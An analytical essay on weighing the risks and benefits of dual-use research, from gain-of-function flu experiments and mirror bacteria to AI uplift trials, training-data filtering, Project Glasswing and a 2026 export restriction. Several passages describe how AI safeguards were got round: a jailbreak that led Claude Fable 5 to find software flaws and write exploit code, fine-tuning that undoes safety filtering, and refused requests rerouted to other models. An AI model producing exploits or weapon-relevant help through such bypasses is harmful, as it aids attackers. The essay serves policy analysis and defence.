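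They also questioned what he had inferred from the absence of viral infections. If an event has not occurred in n laboratory-years, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, nearly as high as the 0.2% they had started with. Likewise, none of the six ferrets that caught the modified virus through the air died, but with so few animals the true death rate could be as high as 46%.

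Their best objection was that an accident can bypass every safeguard at once. In all three recent CDC incidents, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The people who received it had no reason to take drugs or go into quarantine. Fouchier multiplied as if the safeguards fail independently. An analyst makes the same mistake by multiplying likelihood ratios for findings that share a cause.

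Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone carries the virus out by mistake and infects an unprepared colleague, and a 5% chance that such an infection spreads worldwide. The risk of a pandemic would be 1 in 2 million per year, more than 16,000 times Fouchier's upper figure. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, this gives about 8 to 700 expected deaths a year. Any estimate as low as Fouchier's requires near-certainty that nobody will ever make such a mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has the opposite weakness, because it applies an average for ordinary laboratories to one with unusually strong precautions.

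Fouchier also pointed out that flu pandemics arise in nature about every 30 years, far more often than he expected laboratories to cause them. But that danger exists with or without the research, so the relevant benefit is how much the research reduces it. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, a laboratory with a 0.01–0.1% yearly chance of starting one would have to reduce the harm from natural ones by about 0.3–3% to offset the risk it adds.

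Scientists cannot easily argue that the risk is low and the benefit high, because both depend on whether results in ferrets hold in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of the strains made transmissible in ferrets would be dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter as large, but three of every four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms. Fouchier had already argued that scientists can learn how transmission works from an animal model even if it does not predict what happens in people. That is true of basic science, but the original case for the work was that it would help officials recognise dangerous wild viruses.

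### Gryphon's study

NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) reports that NIH commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, an American consulting firm, and a separate ethical analysis. Casagrande led Gryphon's eight-month study, which *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) divides into a quantitative estimate of accident risk, a "semi-quantitative" estimate of misuse risk and an assessment of benefits.

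To assess the risk of accidents, Gryphon's analysts listed the ways laboratory work could go wrong, such as a spill or a torn glove. They estimated how often each would infect a worker or release a virus, then modelled whether the resulting outbreak would die out or spread. Few laboratories had recorded how often their staff made mistakes, so the analysts borrowed error rates from other industries. Because the estimates of absolute risk were uncertain, they focused on how much more dangerous a modified strain was than the natural one.

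A comparison depends heavily on its baseline. If the baseline is the strain that caused the 1918 pandemic, a modified virus can be rated no riskier and still be capable of killing millions. When Casagrande presented the study's gaps to the National Academy of Sciences in February 2016, he set aside time to discuss the use of the 1918 strain.

The risk of misuse is harder to estimate because a thief chooses what to steal and when. Past thefts and attacks are rare, and they are poor evidence of what someone might do with a newly created strain. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, notes that such risks may be impossible to estimate with confidence. Gryphon therefore worked partly backwards, asking how often someone would have to steal and release a virus for misuse to be as dangerous as accidents.

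*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses Gryphon's estimate that research of this kind in the United States has a 0.002–0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. The paper doubles this figure to include misuse, which it treats as equally serious, and multiplies it by four because it assumes that the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016–0.8% a year. Gryphon's estimate for the whole country is no higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's for a single laboratory. But even Gryphon's lowest figure is nearly 7,000 times the risk from a hundred laboratories as safe as Fouchier believed his to be.

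The same paper reports Gryphon's estimate that a laboratory outbreak of an ordinary flu strain could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Combined with the accident figures, that gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from American research. Gryphon's analysts described the benefits in words, drawing on the literature and interviews with scientists and health officials, but produced no comparable number for lives saved. For example, some experiments help manufacturers grow vaccine strains, and others give researchers animals for testing coronavirus drugs.

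To quantify the benefit of one experiment, an analyst would have to estimate the chance that it produces the hoped-for finding, the chance that a vaccine maker or health agency acts on it in time, and how many lives that would save, then subtract what other research could have achieved with the same money. Analysts have some records for estimating accident rates but almost no evidence for estimating the benefit to surveillance because, as Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out, nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. CDC scientists sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had flagged, so officials were using the results, but it is unknown whether this improved their decisions.

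Supporters can argue that the greatest benefits of science are often unexpected, but Lipsitch and Inglesby make the good point that this is equally true of whatever research the money would otherwise support. Reviewers who cannot measure a benefit can still ask whether it could plausibly be large enough to outweigh the expected harm. If that harm is 80 deaths a year, a modest improvement in vaccines would justify the work, but if it is 80,000, only a very large improvement would.

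The public had little chance to check Gryphon's analysis before the board discussed it in January 2016. Klotz had less than a month to respond to about a thousand pages, and *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents. In May the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra review before funding.

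### Could a safer experiment answer the question?

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took a necessity test from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that judges set out after the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the code, scientists may put human life at risk only if the benefit is large enough and they cannot get it by safer means. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that other approaches, such as comparing viruses already circulating in birds and people or working on a vaccine against all flu strains, would be safer than these experiments and do more for surveillance and vaccine design.

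In *Reply to "Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?"*, Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014) answered that the ferret experiments gave unequivocal evidence that bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that nothing else could have proved this definitively, but said they saw no effect on preparations for an H5N1 pandemic. Some governments were stockpiling vaccine before the experiments.

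The two sides applied the test to different purposes. The experiment is necessary if the purpose is to find out whether H5N1 can spread between mammals, but it has many substitutes if the purpose is to protect people from flu. A scientist can therefore pass the test by describing the purpose very narrowly, as answering a question that only one experiment could settle, whereas Iran could pass by describing its purpose very broadly. Reviewers need to start from the health benefit that persuaded the public to pay for the research, and ask what a doctor, vaccine maker or health agency would do differently with the answer.

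Casadevall and colleagues also argued that funding these experiments does not take money from other flu research, because public concern might bring in extra funds. It might, but funders could also spend the extra money on safer work, and the argument succeeds only if that money is available only for the risky experiments.

### American policy since 2017

In January 2017 the White House published guidance on reviewing experiments likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic virus. That December the health department, which oversees NIH, adopted a framework based on the guidance and lifted the funding pause. Under the framework, a department panel had to find, among other things, that an experiment's benefits justified its risks and that no equally effective, less risky method could answer the same question. The second requirement made necessity a condition of funding, but it tested whether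 the experiment was needed to answer the scientist's question rather than to achieve the health goal.

The panel reviewed only three projects in about its first five years. It approved work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. The department did not publish the reviewers' names or reasoning, so outsiders couldn't check for conflicts of interest or see how the reviewers had weighed benefits that Gryphon had been unable to measure.

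A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, but they took more than a year. NIH suspended 40 projects in the meantime, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

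The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) sets the current rules. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition of this research. The policy bars federal funds for work that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or immunity, widening the range of species it infects and recreating an extinct agent. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens.

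Research that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may go ahead after a new review board has checked that it does not fall under the ban. Whether a project can proceed therefore depends largely on whether its risk is judged substantial or only potential. Under a footnote to the definition of banned work, reviewers must also weigh any contribution to vaccines or drugs against the possible harm, so deciding what the ban covers still involves a cost-benefit test. The policy does not explicitly require a search for a safer experiment, and the board will write its own review criteria.

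Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told Huxiu's source that the new US government policy on dangerous gain-of-function research could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said its aim was to chill all research on infectious disease. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the policy because it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and preferred case-by-case review of the grey areas to any list.

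Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they issue it and set up the reviews. Privately funded research is outside the ban, and the government would need new legislation to stop it, as Jones Day (2026) noted in November. Purely computational biology, including most work on AI models, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern".

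### Who judges

Under the 2026 policy, scientists who apply for federal money first classify their own proposals. They know the work best, but they lose time and perhaps the grant if they call it dangerous. A committee of at least five people at their institution then helps assess any work that may be risky. Its members must have no conflict of interest with the research, although their institution also stands to gain from the grant.

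The new national board is meant to be more independent. It must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though it is unclear from the policy whether the names will be public. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants declared harmless. But the funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it, and it only makes recommendations to the agencies, which decide. The penalties, however, create a bias toward caution, because an institution that misses dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, while nobody is penalized for blocking a useful experiment.

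Neutral experts are scarce. Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and NIH funded his research and that he was an inventor on a patent for a flu technique. Michael Imperiale, who wrote in defence of the ferret experiments, sat on the NSABB, which had reviewed them. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no grants at stake in those experiments, but they had already concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits when they called for an impartial assessment. Disclosing these interests informs readers but does not correct the estimates. Reviewers can do more by publishing each input to their estimates, as both sides did in 2014 and 2015, so that a reader who doubts a factor of 100 can replace it.

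### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists sometimes decide against pursuing a capability they had wanted. Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists already make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built from these opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports a 2024 estimate that the ability to do so was at least a decade away.

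In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally control bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it escaped and found enough food, it might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance.

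Several members of the group had previously regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal. Scientists are unlikely to give up something they wanted without strong reasons, so their judgement when they do is better evidence than Fouchier's defence of his own laboratory. But this group gave up fairly little, since none of them had a mirror bacterium to destroy and they wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

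The necessity test helps explain why they could agree. Mirror bacteria might produce mirror drugs cheaply, but chemists can make many of those molecules without a living cell. The group was therefore weighing a possible worldwide catastrophe mainly against lower production costs and the scientific interest of building such an organism. That comparison is much easier than the one over bird flu, where supporters claimed that the dangerous experiment would itself help prevent a pandemic.

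The main scientific objection is that nobody has observed how a mirror organism behaves. British government advisers noted that its reversed molecules might help it evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). It would also find fewer usable nutrients. The 38 scientists responded to this uncertainty by saying that nobody should build one without convincing evidence that it is safe. This is sensible when the benefit is small and an escape could be irreversible, but such evidence would be hard to obtain without making the organism.

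Others doubt that a ban is the right response at this stage, and Huxiu describes scientists as divided. Banning only the finished organism would leave most of the steps towards it legal, but a wider ban could stop useful work. A better way to make large mirror proteins, for instance, could help drug companies and also bring a mirror cell closer. The American policy applies to the organism itself. A footnote lists creating mirror organisms among the outcomes that federal money may not support, but no government has yet passed a law against making one.

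## AI capabilities: measured benefit and harm

Gryphon's analysts had few records of laboratory mistakes to work from, but researchers who study AI can run experiments. They give a model to one group, withhold it from another and compare how well the two groups do the same task. The difference, called uplift, is how much better people do with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. Uplift can count as a benefit or a harm in a cost-benefit test, because a novice who learns faster how to grow cells may be a student or planning an attack.

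### Novices in the laboratory

The largest trial of this kind ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had a full laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

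Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

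Partial progress is more informative. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is suggestive at best.

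The participants had trouble getting good help from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone do it. The models often made errors in the genetic engineering task, and a novice is unlikely to notice them. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The models helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two could be compared. The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.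 Also, only 47 participants, who had science backgrounds, were randomly assigned to one condition; the other ten alternated between the two. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The models on their own often did better than the novices using them.

The two results are consistent if novices struggle most with the manual and visual skills of laboratory work, and models mostly provide knowledge that can be put into words. Novices' lack of these skills may protect the public for a while. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because people are getting better at using models and the models are changing.

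Both studies tested models from 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants in the laboratory study also gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Much stronger models have come out since. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size with the newer models, so the best measurements of harm come from models that few people would now choose.

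The trials also don't measure whether trained scientists work faster, which is the benefit developers usually claim. An analyst who used the 1.4 as the harm figure in a cost-benefit test would still have no comparable figure for the benefit.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

The necessity test suggests a way around this. If a model could be about as useful to science without the knowledge a weapon-maker would want, its developer would have no good reason to train it on that knowledge.

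In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters to remove documents about biological threats from a large body of text, then trained several language models from scratch on what remained. The models did much worse on questions about such threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, which quickly undoes most safeguards that developers add after the initial training. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

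This is good evidence that dangerous knowledge can be left out of a model without harming unrelated abilities, but the models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters each. They could also still use dangerous information when given it, so a filtered model that can search the web regains part of what it lost. The effect on related abilities remains unknown, which matters for work such as vaccine research that requires knowledge very close to what the filters removed.

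That drawback is easier to see in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi and colleagues (2025) excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. As they intended, the model was then about as good as chance at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, while it still did well on human genes and bacteria. The exclusion made almost no difference to researchers studying inherited disease, but it removed most of what the model could have offered someone designing a vaccine.

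The exclusion was also easier to undo than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, recovered some of the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on a modest number of viral genomes. The general patterns the model had learned from other organisms probably carried over, and the missing genomes were in public databases. Leaving data out passes the necessity test well for users who never needed the missing ability, but it deters casual misuse of a downloadable model more than it stops a competent laboratory.

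### Risk beyond what is already available

A developer whose model knows something dangerous can reply that a search engine or a rival's model knows it too. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a capability adds beyond what is already available without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the capability − expected harm without it

The second term changes even when the model stays the same. Anthropic gives an example in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

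Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding about one release, but if every developer relies on it, a large cumulative increase in risk can go unnoticed. Suppose each of ten successive models makes attackers 20% more effective than the best model already on the market. Every developer can honestly say that its own model adds little, yet after the tenth release attackers are about six times as effective as they were before the first (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Someone therefore has to track the total increase as well as what each model adds.

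Benefit should be measured against the same baseline as harm. If four other models can already find a flaw, releasing a fifth hardly helps either attackers or defenders. If a freely downloadable model will catch up in four months, an early release adds only four months of harm and benefit. A developer might do better to use those months to give defenders a head start.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, from general sale and offered it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. In June it began adding about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, offers a similar route to individuals. It relaxes some restrictions for users who prove their identity and do defensive work.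 In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber to the programme, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious or critical software flaws with Claude Mythos. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* adds that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws Anthropic had rated serious in open-source software, and judged 91% to be real and 62% to be as serious as claimed. The same capability can also be used for attacks. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated cyberattacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests.

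Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and few of the flaws Anthropic has disclosed have been fixed. On 22 May its public dashboard showed 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects and 97 patched (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it without the details. By 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 findings. Anthropic had published entries for 7,349 of them, and Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck sorted these by status, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

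| Status of published finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Real, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives a fix rate of about 0.6%. That is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. They had fixed about 4% of the published flaws that had reached them. The count of 217 also leaves out much of the work that partners did on their own products, since Mozilla alone made 271 fixes. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the number of flaws verified under Glasswing at 129,000 or more in October, so the dashboard probably covers only part of the project.

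The trend for open-source software is still discouraging. If the May and November counts are comparable, maintainers fixed about 22 flaws a month, and at that rate they would need 18 years to clear the 4,866. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Some reports also waste their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool used by a huge number of programs, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws. Anthropic claims that 94% of its findings are real, and results from one heavily studied program can't refute an average. But Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, and they can infer little about those reports from the 94% figure.

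Even the number of fixes is a poor measure of benefit, because a fix prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributed 442 entries in the standard public register of flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers are known to have exploited two of them. This low number could mean either that the fixes came in time or that few of the flaws were worth an attacker's trouble.

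A few flaws can matter more than thousands of others. In late October, governments and companies rushed to update their systems after researchers using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. A benefit of that size could justify a whole programme, though the same discovery by attackers would have been a disaster.

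### The June restriction

In June 2026 the US government tried a much blunter restriction. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Late on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

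In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports a second concern, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, in what amounts to a marginal risk test (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Several found the same flaws, and all of those it tested could write the same exploit. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers no capability that they couldn't get from weaker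 models.

The test settles the question for that one technique, but it doesn't show what a better technique would get out of Fable, which may be what worried officials. A government that sees one safeguard fail has some reason to wonder about the others. Anthropic also ran the test itself, while its newest product was off the market. Government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, but Anthropic is the only public source for this.

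The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

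The necessity test applies to restrictions as well as capabilities, and this ban does badly on it. A filter that took about two weeks to build dealt with the stated problem, so the ban looks much wider than necessary. Officials may not have known on 12 June that a filter would work, and the ban may be why Anthropic built it so fast. Nationality was also a bad way to separate safe from unsafe users, because the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but would not have covered an American criminal.

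The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, even though Anthropic had already widened its margin of caution for Fable. The company has not said how many honest users this affects, so outsiders can't weigh the harm against the benefit.

### Attacks on record

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers the best public evidence of harm. In its annual review, published on 3 November 2026, it counted 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026). These totals don't separate out attacks that used AI. The NCSC predicted that attackers would mostly use AI to carry out familiar attacks on a larger scale, and would seldom use it to find new kinds of flaw.

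Later that month the agency reported a marked increase in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were using the same automated tools that security teams use to test their own networks. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) says that the attackers ran these tools on cheap open models or on access that resellers had obtained illicitly. Some of the attacks broke into systems or put services out of action. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes the weaknesses, none of them new, as weak passwords and systems that owners had left exposed to the internet, sometimes for years. The tools could now find these weaknesses in minutes.

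The recorded harm and the recorded benefit therefore have little to do with each other. Glasswing's partners repair subtle mistakes in code, which does not help a company whose administrator password is easy to guess. Keeping Mythos from the public also would not have stopped attackers who were using cheaper tools.

The evidence about the strongest models is weaker. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August. The restrictions could be working, attackers could have no need for such models, or the best attackers could have escaped notice. The record of attacks would look much as it does now if the restrictions on Mythos had succeeded completely, so it is poor evidence of what an open release would do.

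### Do restrictions hurt defenders more?

Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, thinks that restricting access to cyber-capable AI models hurts defenders. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she first gives the case for restriction. A capable model lets anyone use expertise that takes years to acquire, so limiting access reduces the number of people who can mount a serious attack and gives defenders more time, even if it doesn't stop a determined state. She objects that attack and defence use the same skills, since a defender has to understand how someone might exploit a flaw to decide how urgently to fix it. She recalls that export controls on encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders. She adds that restrictions do the most harm to small firms and public bodies, which could have used AI to make up for the specialists they can't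 afford to hire.

Joshua Saxe, who works on AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers can use open models instead of closed ones. Open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, he says, and attackers can strip out their safeguards. Attackers will avoid relying on closed models because teams monitor those for abuse. He would release the strongest models widely, with monitoring, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack.

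Baloo would ask policymakers whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. That is the right question if the only choices are to release a model to everyone or to nobody. It is incomplete once a developer can choose its users. Let B be the benefit of a general release and R the harm, both measured beyond what other tools already allow. If a restriction would prevent a share a of the harm but also lose a share d of the benefit, it is worth having only if

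a × R > d × B

If a general release would save defenders $10 billion and let attackers do $4 billion of damage, it easily passes Baloo's test. But a restriction that prevented half the damage would save $2 billion, so it would be better than a general release if it cost defenders less than a fifth of their benefit. The dispute is therefore about what share of the damage a restriction would prevent and what share of the defenders' benefit it would remove.

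Saxe's argument implies that *a* is close to zero, since a blocked attacker just picks an open model. The NCSC's report supports this for the attacks Britain saw this autumn, but Anthropic's records do not. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and its September report describes Russian spies and criminal gangs who ran large parts of their operations through Claude despite the monitoring. Evidently many attackers find closed models worth the risk of a ban. Monitoring caught these groups, but one gang had taken only hours to go from first access to stealing data in bulk.

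Substitutes also reduce how much defenders lose from restrictions. If an open model is nearly as good, a small firm that Anthropic turns away can use it, and Baloo recommends that defenders use open models. To show that defenders lose more, critics need to explain why attackers can switch more easily. Baloo reasonably argues that attackers don't have to worry about budgets or procurement rules, whereas a hospital, for example, can't put an unfamiliar model on its network the week it comes out.

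Saxe also wrote in July that the situation was not catastrophic and that attackers were mostly using AI to improve familiar tactics. His point about tactics has held up well, since the NCSC saw the same thing in November, but his reassurance now looks weaker. Familiar tactics used at much greater speed overwhelmed security companies with requests for help, according to a Reuters report summarised in TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. One gang told a victim who was ready to pay to wait until the gang had capacity.

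Slow repairs weaken the case for both a restricted release and a wider one. A restricted release gives maintainers a head start of a few months, which does little for those who fix 22 flaws a month. A wider release would send them more reports and give attackers the same flaws, and an attacker needs only one that still works. Defenders would gain more from help with repairs than from either policy. Large organisations may be able to arrange that help themselves. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that a British government pilot using AI found hundreds of possible flaws in the government's own code, and the people who find a flaw there can at least tell someone to fix it.

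Vetting can lower d by giving more defenders access, and Anthropic widened access for approved security teams in October. How well this works depends on how reliable the vetting is. One criminal described in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for responsibly reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Anyone checking his record as a security researcher would have found genuine work.

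### What users say their research is for

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to harmless. One group, which it calls high-risk dual use, includes breaking into a network to test it. The company says that only context separates good uses from bad in this group, namely who is doing the work and with whose permission. A client can confirm that it gave permission. Biologists seldom have an equivalent, because nobody outside the laboratory has to authorise a line of research, and a scientist's own account may be the only evidence of its purpose.

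The September report describes five cases of this kind. In the first, virologists sought help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. In the third, a user had Claude draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The last two cases involved work on venoms and toxins, with painkillers and other medicines as the stated aim. Anthropic says all the users were working scientists and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

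Since every stated purpose was plausible, Anthropic's investigators looked at other things. Most of them have an innocent explanation as well.

| What made investigators suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The experiments would make a virus more dangerous | Scientists also do this to learn which wild viruses to watch |
| Civilian researchers planned to work at a military institute | Armies pay for vaccine research |
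| Users hid their location or used throwaway accounts | Anthropic doesn't serve their region, so anyone there must hide to use Claude |
| A platform sent requests that Claude would refuse to a rival's model | Filters also refuse harmless requests |
| A user told Claude to keep the names of toxins vague in progress reports | Researchers protect unpublished results |

The third row resembles Iraq's secrecy about its aluminium tubes. When a rule forbids something whatever its purpose, people with innocent purposes hide it as well as people with guilty ones. The vague names are more troubling, because the user was writing to the programme funding the work, and a funder would normally expect to know what it was paying for.

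Anthropic can't say how strong any of these signals is without knowing how often honest scientists show them too. As one clue, it reports that a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 10,000 biologists using a model wants a weapon, and that these biologists are 50 times as likely as the others to show some combination of signals. About 199 of every 200 people with that combination would be innocent. Blocking all 200 might still be right if the potential harm were severe enough, but it would be wrong to call them suspects.

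Classifiers are better at identifying content than purpose. They blocked the chikungunya requests and confined the bird flu researcher to weak, older models, which gave what Anthropic considers mostly clerical help. They allowed the poxvirus application because its aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. By design, they also allowed most of the toxin work, because blocking it would have stopped drug research. A refusal protects people only to the extent that the other models available are less useful. The platform serving the chikungunya researchers began sending such requests to more permissive models, and its operator was back on Claude within days of a ban.

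Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on people and institutions and some record of what they do. Checking an institution helps more than another ambiguous signal would, because it changes the starting probability of misuse. But a trusted-user programme establishes who someone is, and the hardest cases involve people who are honest about their identity. Fouchier would have passed any identity check, as would most of Biopreparat's staff. Anthropic points out that thousands of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

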